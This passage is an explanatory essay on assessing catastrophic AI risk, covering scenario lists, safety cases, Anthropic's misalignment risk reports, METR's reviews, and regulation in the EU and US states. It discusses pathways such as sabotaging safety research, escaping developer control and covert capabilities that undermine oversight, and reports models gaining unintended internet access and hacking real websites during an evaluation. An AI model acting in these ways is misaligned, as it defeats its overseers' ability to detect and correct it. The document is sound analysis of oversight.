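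Past incidents give some help in estimating how much of the risk a list covers. If 15 of the last 20 harmful incidents matched a scenario that was already on the list, the assessor might start from 75% and adjust for how much harm each did. But assessors think of common incidents most easily, so the share of catastrophes that match the list is probably lower. People also tend to be too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. Most assessors will therefore probably allow too little for scenarios missing from the list.

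An assessor who includes an allowance at least has to state an assumption that would otherwise be hidden. A developer who leaves the row out is claiming that c is 100%, which few would want to defend. However, the row doesn't identify anything to prevent, and Japan's "residual risk" suggests that people may fill it in and forget about it.

### Comparing two teams' lists

If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many scenarios both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

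Suppose team A finds 30 scenarios and team B finds 24, including 18 (60%) of A's. If B also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing.

This works only if the teams are independent and every scenario is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 80 scenarios, 40 obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has a 75% chance of finding each obvious one and a 5% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each list will contain 32 scenarios, with about 23 in common. The method would put the total at about 45, even though nearly 40 scenarios are missing from both lists. If the teams have read the same papers, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be even lower.

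A small overlap is therefore good evidence that the lists are incomplete, but a large overlap is weak evidence that they are complete. The method also counts scenarios rather than measuring risk, and a scenario that both teams missed could be worse than all the others combined. Someone has to decide when two differently worded scenarios are the same. The exercise is still worth doing, because each team gets a list of scenarios it overlooked.

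### Updates after incidents

If an incident matches no scenario on the list, the list was incomplete, and the incident usually shows what to add. A developer could commit to revising its assessment after any such incident.

AI incident records often leave out important details. Jackson and colleagues explain that many don't describe what the AI system did. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources have confirmed that it did. Developers may also be more willing to publicise their successes than their failures.

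A few years without surprises are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, which probably wouldn't have happened yet anyway. People can also learn too narrow a lesson from the incidents they see. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that managers on flood plains treated recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. NAIIC criticised Japan for revising its nuclear laws only as a stopgap after accidents, which left predictable risks unaddressed. Developers should therefore also update their lists after near misses, accidents in other industries and large improvements in what their models can do.

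### Safeguards that work across scenarios

Some safeguards reduce risk whether or not anybody has listed the scenario they protect against. A hospital that keeps an offline copy of its patient records can recover from a criminal's attack, an AI agent's mistake or a fire in the data centre. NAIIC thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan had adopted measures that the US ordered for its nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The measures were designed for terrorism, but a plant that can keep its reactors cool after an attack may also be able to do so after a flood.

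The government's inquiry recommended preparing for disasters that could devastate large areas, however unlikely they are. It also wanted emergency planners to imagine that they and their families lived near a plant, and to work through the worst that could happen to them. Planners who start from the victims don't need to know how the accident began, but they still have to choose which harms to plan for in this way, because no government can prepare for everything.

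Nobody can calculate how much a general safeguard lowers the risk from scenarios that nobody has described. A general safeguard may also share a weakness with the safeguards it is meant to back up. Japan had chosen six hospitals to give initial treatment to radiation casualties from the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but four were inside the evacuation area and couldn't provide it. Three of the plant's 13 emergency generators were cooled by air, so they didn't need the seawater pumps, and all three survived the flood. But two were useless because their electrical panels were in a basement that flooded. The third, in a separate building on higher ground, kept running and powered its reactor's cooling.

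## Overall risk levels and scenarios in safety cases

A developer with a list of scenarios and safeguards still has to persuade someone that the overall risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs in Britain do this with a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The top claim in a safety case is about the overall risk. It depends on claims about each listed scenario and on a claim that the list is sufficient, meaning that unlisted scenarios add too little risk to matter. Suppose the hospital with the AI agent will accept one permanent loss of its records in 200 years. Its safety case could divide up that risk as follows:

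- The agent's administrator account causes a loss no more than once in 500 years.
- A mistaken approval and a faulty backup together cause one no more than once in 2,000 years.
- Everything else causes one no more than once in 400 years.

These rates add up to the limit. The hospital can support the claims about the account, the reviewer and the backup with access records and tests. It has much less evidence for the claim about all other causes, which accounts for half of the allowed risk. Without that claim, it would have shown only that the risk from the causes it had thought of was within the limit.

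### Early proposals for AI

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases*, one of the first detailed proposals for using safety cases for AI. Under their proposal, a developer would name the outcomes it must prevent, work out how its AI systems could cause them, and argue that each route is improbable enough. The paper describes four kinds of argument a developer could use.

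| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe |

A developer can use different arguments for different scenarios. Inability is the simplest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable.

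In October 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has four components: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The scope is easy to overlook, but a safety case for a model that answers patients' questions doesn't cover the same model once it has an administrator account.

Clymer and colleagues also proposed that regulators read "risk cases", in which people other than the developer argue that the system is too dangerous. They compared this to putting the AI system on trial. People writing a risk case have an easier task than the developer in one respect, because they need only one convincing scenario, while the developer has to deal with all of them. But they may depend on the developer for the test results needed to show whether their scenario is realistic. They might also exaggerate, and a detailed story can seem more probable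 than it is. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat the risk case as a neutral correction to the safety case.

### From scenarios to tests

Arthur Goemans and colleagues showed how part of a safety case might look in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, in November 2024. Their top claim is that a model lacks the abilities that would create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer supports it in four steps:

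1. Describe scenarios in which the model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack.
2. For each scenario, choose proxy tasks, which stand in for the parts of the attack that the model would have to help with.
3. Decide how to run the tests, including which tools the model can use.
4. Run them and explain what the results imply about each scenario.

If the scenario is an amateur shutting down a water company's pumps, the proxy task might be to break into a small imitation of the company's network. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it couldn't help much with the real attack. This follows only if the imitation is no harder than the real network and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. If the model succeeds, the developer can't use this argument, although the model may still be safe to release for another reason.

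The template is useful because it lets readers criticize each of these steps. If a developer publishes only a test score, readers have to guess which scenario the score bears on and how. But even with a good score on every proxy task, the regulator learns nothing about a scenario that the developer left out in the first step. A developer whose model has become too capable for a test such as Cybench would also need harder tasks or an argument based on safeguards.

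### Confidence in the top claim

A top claim often needs many subclaims to be true at once. Suppose it needs ten, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, her confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To be 95% confident in all ten claims together, she would need to be about 99.5% confident in each. This gives developers a reason to make fewer, vaguer claims. If they merged the ten claims into three broader ones and still gave each 95%, overall confidence would rise to 86%, though nobody would have learned anything new about the system.

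The subclaims are seldom independent. The assessor's confidence that all ten are true is 95% if they must be true or false together, and 50% if no two can be false at the same time. She can find the lower figure by subtracting her total doubt (10 × 5%) from 100%, which is a cautious rule when she doesn't know how the subclaims are related.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so 60% confidence in the argument doesn't imply a 40% chance that the system is unsafe. If the system would still be safe in half of the cases where a subclaim is false, the assessor should be 80% confident that it is safe.

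Small doubts about an argument matter most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator is 95% confident in the calculation, and thinks that the chance would be 1 in 100 if it were wrong. Her overall estimate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

This is six times the developer's figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To lower it, the developer would do better to have someone check the argument than to add another safeguard against a listed scenario.

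In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues studied how to combine such estimates. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, to an argument that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. For the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence, they proposed getting probabilities from language models playing experts, much as Murray and colleagues did. The models see one another's answers and reasons, then estimate again. An assessor can then work upward from these probabilities to the top claim.

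Different developers could easily repeat this procedure, along with its mistakes. Several copies of one model may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve a safety case. They also suggested ranking the "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might fail, so that developers investigate the most important ones first. The ranking could be useful even if nobody trusts the final percentage.

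### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic has come closer than most developers to publishing a full safety case. It began with a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was published with an internal review and a review by METR.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has a much more formal argument. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", for internal use only. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment after safeguards have done their work, and divides it into three parts:

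total expected harm = harm through listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The eight listed pathways are the same as in February and include sabotaging safety research, helping future misaligned models, escaping the company's control, and interfering with governments or other AI developers. Deliberately engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI model caused on purpose.

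Anthropic then divides the harm through listed pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The expected harm from each kind is

probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

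The verdicts are in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No grade | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for probability and harm combined | See previous column | Low |

This structure lets readers pinpoint where two people disagree. For example, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the "somewhat low" in the second row. He doubts that the company would have prevented harm from pervasive misalignment if it had failed to notice the misalignment.

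But readers have to guess the numbers, as with METR's "plausibly". "Very unlikely" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, a tenfold difference in expected harm.

Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without being noticed. This claim isn't in the formula, but it supports many of the others. Anthropic often reasons that a kind of misalignment probably doesn't exist because nobody has seen it, which is good evidence only if somebody would have seen it if it existed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

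A risk estimate can depend heavily on a shared assumption. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four independent lines of evidence would each miss a dangerous kind of misalignment 30% of the time. The chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model can hide the misalignment from all of them, that chance rises to about 5.8%, roughly seven times as high. A fifth line of evidence with the same weakness would barely lower that figure.

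Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it suggests. He points out that AI models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review that it began after problems at OpenAI. These models weren't necessarily hiding anything, but the episode is evidence against assuming that a problem doesn't exist because nobody has reported it.

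### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic lists eight pathways, but its claim that its threat modelling is sufficient also has to cover every pathway it did not list. Its case is partly that it searched carefully and these eight were the possibilities it could think of. It also argues that each of the eight is either unlikely to happen or likely to be caught in time. This second argument supports its claims about the eight much better than its claim that there are no other important pathways.

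Mowshowitz calls the list useful but not sufficient for the role Anthropic gives it. He compares it to testing a model on examples it has already seen. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then thought about how to deal with each, so its success with them doesn't show how it would cope with a danger it hadn't expected. A better test would be for outsiders to write several new scenarios and see whether existing safeguards worked against them. These scenarios would still be only a sample, but the developer wouldn't have chosen them.

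Anthropic also leaves honest mistakes and sloppy code out of its definition of the risk, because it is assessing misalignment. Mowshowitz objects that the failures at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did mostly incidental harm. The harm included accidental damage to the process for training models, which also affected safety research. An assessor could correctly grade the risk from misalignment as low, and an AI system could still cause a similar disaster by accident. She should therefore cover accidents elsewhere in the safety case or say clearly that the grade doesn't include them.

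### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic still thought its claims about the listed pathways implied very low risk, but it raised the overall grade because it had become more uncertain. This is sensible because the possibility that an argument is flawed can account for most of the risk, as in the example of the mistaken calculation.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic couldn't have graded the overall risk "very low" because it graded the risk from engineered misalignment "low". The overall risk must be at least as large as each of its parts, but the grades alone can't show how much larger it is.

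| Assessment | Grade for misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 *Risk Report* | Very low, but not negligible |
| Report on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 *Risk Report* | Low |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Low |

Anthropic kept the grade for Mythos Preview at "very low" even though it thought the risk had risen, and warned that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. A regulator who compared only the grades would have seen no change until August, when the grade became "low". It has stayed there since, and Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had also graded Claude Mythos 5.2 "low".

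### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments and repeatedly accepted the risk grade while disputing the argument for it. The clearest example is its May review of the February report's section on automated research and development. The risk is that AI could take over research and speed it up so much that some countries or companies gain enormous power, or people lose control. Anthropic had graded this risk "very low".

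METR agreed with the grade but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before it could automate all of it.

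METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on what people had learned since Claude Opus 4.6's release. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and there were no public reports of the model doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, but still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

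In October, three METR researchers reviewed the August argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

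METR had much more information when it returned to automated research in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

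An early warning threshold can be crossed while the risk is still low, because it is meant to give people time to act. A regulator who looked only at the risk grade would have missed the disagreement that mattered most for the next few months.

These reviews are some evidence that Anthropic's grades were right, because METR reached the same conclusions partly from other information, but they are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's method works.

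The reasons behind a risk estimate matter more when a new model arrives. Suppose two assessors agree that a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks it lacks the ability, and the other thinks it has the ability but safeguards would stop it. If the next model is much more capable, the first assessor should raise her estimate sharply, while the second may not need to. A regulator who recorded only the number they agreed on wouldn't know whose estimate to revisit. Similarly, METR's tests of Opus 4.6 couldn't support a "very low" grade for a more capable successor.

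### What outsiders can check

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussions of "auditing" safety are premature given the state of the science. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test.

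This criticism also applies to Anthropic's August argument, although it is more structured than most. An outsider can check whether its conclusions follow from its claims, but would find it much harder to prove that "somewhat likely" was wrong. Claude wrote a review for the August report and, according to Mowshowitz, raised a similar worry about the alignment assessment. The review could help readers find weak points, but it isn't independent, because the assessment was partly about Claude models.

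Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe how the missing evidence affected its conclusions.

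This is a reasonable compromise if publishing the evidence would accelerate a dangerous race. But readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with access to the full version could ask another team to interpret the same evidence. If that team reached a different conclusion, the regulator would learn that the grade depended heavily on who had read the evidence.

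### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, made a more basic criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous.

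The best-known example of the problem is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The safety case listed the danger of fire in that part of the aircraft but rated a fuel leak there as improbable.

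In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation for the British government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work.

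The people reading the safety case needed to challenge the reasoning that led from the listed hazards to the overall grade. A complete list of scenarios wouldn't have prevented this failure, since the fire hazard was already on the list. A more pessimistic overall grade might not have prevented it either, unless somebody had checked which hazards were still open.

Haddon-Cave didn't conclude that Britain should abandon safety cases. He thought that a competent one would have revealed the danger and saved the aircraft. He recommended shorter, simpler documents and wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind their authors to look for risks. (He meant a new name for the same document, whereas Clymer and colleagues meant a separate document by the developer's opponents.)

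Leveson's criticism also applies to other kinds of assessment, since an engineer can fill in a fault tree or a risk matrix while hoping to find that everything is fine. A safety case at least gives critics a written argument to dispute. METR found the missing survey answer because Anthropic had based a claim on the survey and shared the results. The miscount probably favoured Anthropic's conclusion, as Leveson would expect, but it could easily have been an ordinary mistake.

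Developers can also publish evidence against themselves. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's admission in the August document that filters meant to prevent help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because they revealed alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. Still, the company chose what to investigate and how much weight to give the results.

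Outside risk cases would be a stronger remedy if their authors could see the evidence and publish their findings. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they didn't change any of their conclusions during its checks. But if a developer can veto a review, readers can't take the absence of a damning one as good news. A regulator could solve this by choosing the authors itself and receiving their risk case directly, even if it had to keep some of the case secret.

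## What regulators ask developers to report

An overall risk level and a list of scenarios give a regulator different information, so it makes sense to ask developers for both. Regulators in several older industries already do something like this.

### Fixed requirements and probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares how five industries deal with the risk of disaster and finds that all of them combine deterministic and probabilistic approaches. In the deterministic approach, engineers take a severe event and show that the system would withstand it, however unlikely the event is. In the probabilistic approach, analysts estimate how often many different events happen and how much harm they do.

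| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must protect the core after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure in a safety system happens too | Frequency of core damage, radioactive releases and harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must climb safely after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Grid of likelihood and severity |
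| Cybersecurity | Severity score for each software flaw, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Simulated yearly losses |
| Finance | Banks test whether they would survive a severe recession | Value-at-risk and expected shortfall |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must show that the hull keeps water out and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for some new equipment, such as lithium-ion batteries |

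In nuclear power, the two approaches complement each other. The pipe-break test sets a minimum standard that every reactor must meet. The probability calculation can uncover combinations of small failures and human errors that nobody would have picked for a test, like the one at Three Mile Island.

The paper describes the common pattern as firm guarantees against unacceptable events plus probability estimates for everything else. Some of its examples fall short of this pattern. A severity score rates how bad a software flaw is but guarantees nothing. The Navy keeps probabilities out of its core submarine certification because nobody can verify them. Engineering guarantees also cover only the events they list. Fukushima's seawalls met such a guarantee, but the tsunami that hit them was larger than the guarantee covered.

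The paper argues that some AI harms would be so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. No developer can do this yet. A general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to list every possible accident, models can find ways around safety rules, and nobody can run a realistic test of a catastrophic loss of control. The paper therefore calls for urgent research into AI systems that can be proved safe. In the meantime, a regulator can describe a severe event and ask a developer what would happen, roughly as banking supervisors do.

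### Value-at-risk and bank stress tests

A bank's managers can compare its value-at-risk with its "risk appetite", the amount of risk they have decided to accept. But value-at-risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the cut-off could be. For example, two banks might both report a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $1 million. The first never loses more than $2 million in a day. The second has promised to compensate investors if house prices collapse, which would cost it $500 million in one day. If that happens on one day in 10,000, it barely affects the value-at-risk. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 5% of days, would rise by only about $1 million, because it averages the $500 million over the worst 500 of those 10,000 days.

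Supervisors such as the US Federal Reserve therefore also require stress tests. They choose a severe but plausible scenario, much like the UK's reasonable worst case, and each bank works out what it would lose. A test in which house prices collapsed would reveal the second bank's $500 million loss without anyone having to estimate how likely the collapse was. If the bank had only $300 million of capital to absorb losses, the supervisor would know that it could fail.

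The stress test also has gaps. A third bank with a huge bet on a foreign currency could easily pass the house-price test. Its value-at-risk would at least include the currency bet, because that calculation covers everything the bank holds, even holdings no supervisor has thought about.

An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by setting a limit on the overall risk level and adding a few scenarios that every developer must address. The regulator should probably give the scenarios more weight than a banking supervisor does. Banks can check a one-day value-at-risk estimate against results from hundreds of trading days a year, but an AI developer has no record of catastrophes to check its estimate against.

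### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union comes closer than any American state to asking developers for both overall risk levels and specific scenarios. Its main AI law, the AI Act, places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that one way to meet these duties is to follow the Code's safety and security chapter.

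Following the Code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties behind it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show compliance in another way. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

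The table goes through the Code's main measures on risk assessment, with an invented example of what a developer might do under each.

| Measure | What the developer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Identifies the systemic risks from its model | Large cyberattacks |
| 2.2 | Develops scenarios for each risk | Criminals use the model to spread ransomware through hundreds of hospitals |
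| 3.1 and 3.2 | Gathers outside information and tests the model | Records of past attacks, and the model's results on hacking tests |
| 3.3 | Models the risk | The steps from breaking in to encrypting patient records |
| 3.4 | Estimates the risk | "Moderate", or a 0.5% to 2% chance a year of more than $1 billion in damage |
| 4.1 | Sets criteria for an acceptable risk and applies them | The model can't yet run such an attack without expert help |

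Signatories to the Code commit to "developing systemic risk scenarios for each identified systemic risk". They have much more freedom under Measure 3.4, which lets them express the risk estimate as a score or a matrix, in words or in numbers. A developer could therefore comply with that measure by giving its estimate as "moderate", but the chapter also requires it to develop the scenarios and model the risk.

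The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a vague standard for risk modelling. Signatories will often have to use methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the Code doesn't define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on what it is. Murray and colleagues' method produces a probability distribution of yearly losses, while Wisakanto and colleagues' produces wide bands. A developer could defend using either, and a regulator would struggle to compare the results.

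The acceptance criteria don't have to be numerical either. METR has written a template, *Safety Security Framework*, for developers who want to follow the Code. Its example of an unacceptable tier for cyberattacks is a model that can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own, with no probability or amount of damage specified. METR does tell developers to consider the likely scale and probability of harm when they decide what is unacceptable. But a developer could estimate a 2% chance of a disaster under Measure 3.4 and then base its decision under Measure 4.1 mostly on what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues would accept this for now, since they trust capability thresholds more than current risk estimates. So the EU asks developers for an overall judgement on each risk but doesn't set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

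### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

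This definition leaves out most of the expected loss from System X, the invented model in the first section. No single fraud or attack on a hospital reaches $1 billion, and the attack on the power grid counts only if the AI acted largely by itself. If people directed that attack, only the pandemic counts, and it makes up a twentieth of the expected loss. The definition is defensible for a law about catastrophes, but a developer's low rating for "catastrophic risk" doesn't mean that its model does little harm.

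California's SB 53 requires the most reporting from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must publish a framework with their capability thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

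A developer has to explain how it assesses and manages the risk, but it could give the result as just "low". According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The developer therefore seems free to leave out probabilities and specific scenarios. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but "low" would be hard to prove false. This creates a bad incentive to be vague, because a developer that published "less than 1 in 10,000 a year" would take a bigger legal risk than one that published a vague grade.

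How much this matters depends on how California carries out the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand AI risks, but people may get hurt if they wait. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials have ways to verify their claims. The report says that choices such as how much detail to require in companies' frameworks will shape the law's effect for years.

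If the law is meant to produce evidence for future policy, as this account holds, officials need to learn which scenarios companies worry about and why they think their safeguards work. Bare grades of "low" would defeat that purpose because they would give officials almost nothing to verify. The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

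Critics think even detailed disclosure is not enough. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" and points to companies' own statements that their models might help people create biological threats. SB 53 sets no risk threshold, so it would not stop a developer from releasing a model after publishing an honest assessment that the risk was high, though the publicity might.

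New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

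Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds outside audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

As in California, a framework has to contain more than a grade, but the audits could have a greater effect on how much a grade can be trusted. An auditor who can examine the scenarios behind a "low" grade may find that they don't support it. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework would have to pass a company whose framework requires only a grade.

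### The terrorism insurance data call

Developers write their own scenarios under all these laws, whereas in terrorism insurance the US Treasury writes them for insurers. In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a programme under which the government shares insurers' losses from a very large attack. The Treasury needs to know what such an attack might cost but has few past attacks to learn from, so every year since 2017 it has described a hypothetical one and asked insurers to estimate what they would have to pay.

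The scenarios are very specific. In one that Carpenter and colleagues reproduce in their paper on dark speculation, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium through Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specified the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction so that insurers could identify which of their customers were in the affected area.

The exercise is part of a wider "data call" that insurers must answer by law. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), the scenario changes every year, and small insurers are exempt from questions about it. Larger insurers send their estimates through a secure portal to a company that combines them.

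In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the results alongside those for the previous year's scenario, an attack on Newark, New Jersey.

| | Newark (2025) | Ashburn (2026) |
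|---|---|---|
| Insured losses | $1.5 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Government's initial share | $0.3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Types of insurer that would receive government money | Two of three | All three |

About $12.9 billion of the Ashburn losses came from the cyberattack and its effects on cloud services. Recamara (2026) points out in *TRIA has never paid a claim* that 88% of the losses therefore fell in a category of insurance that the programme's designers didn't have in mind. The programme has never had to pay out, so no claim could have revealed this, and neither could an average yearly loss for all terrorism.

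Except in 2020, the Treasury has not asked insurers to include lawsuits against their policyholders in these estimates, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom. Such claims made up an estimated 12% of the losses from the 2001 attacks. If they made up the same share in the Ashburn scenario, the total would be about $16.6 billion.

The Ashburn result also has no probability attached, so the Treasury can't use it to estimate the average annual cost of terrorism. For cyberattacks, it therefore also runs probabilistic models, which simulate thousands of possible years and produce an expected loss and a risk curve. For a portfolio based on data from 23 small insurers, the expected loss was $20.5 million a year. The Federal Insurance Office reports named scenarios and overall figures in the same document, for much the same reasons that banking supervisors use both.

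### A data call for AI

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Governments and researchers already hold war games about AI, but these don't normally produce a systematic estimate of the total losses. Insurers have the staff, software and routines to make one. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year, which is very little compared with the losses it studies.

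EconoFact reports that insurers are often not confident they could cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data for predicting them. The proposal partly avoids this problem, since an insurer can work out what it would owe if an AI system shut down a thousand hospitals without knowing how likely that is. Carpenter and colleagues also note that many AI catastrophes would cause familiar kinds of damage, and that terrorism was considered uninsurable in late 2001 but now has an insurance market.

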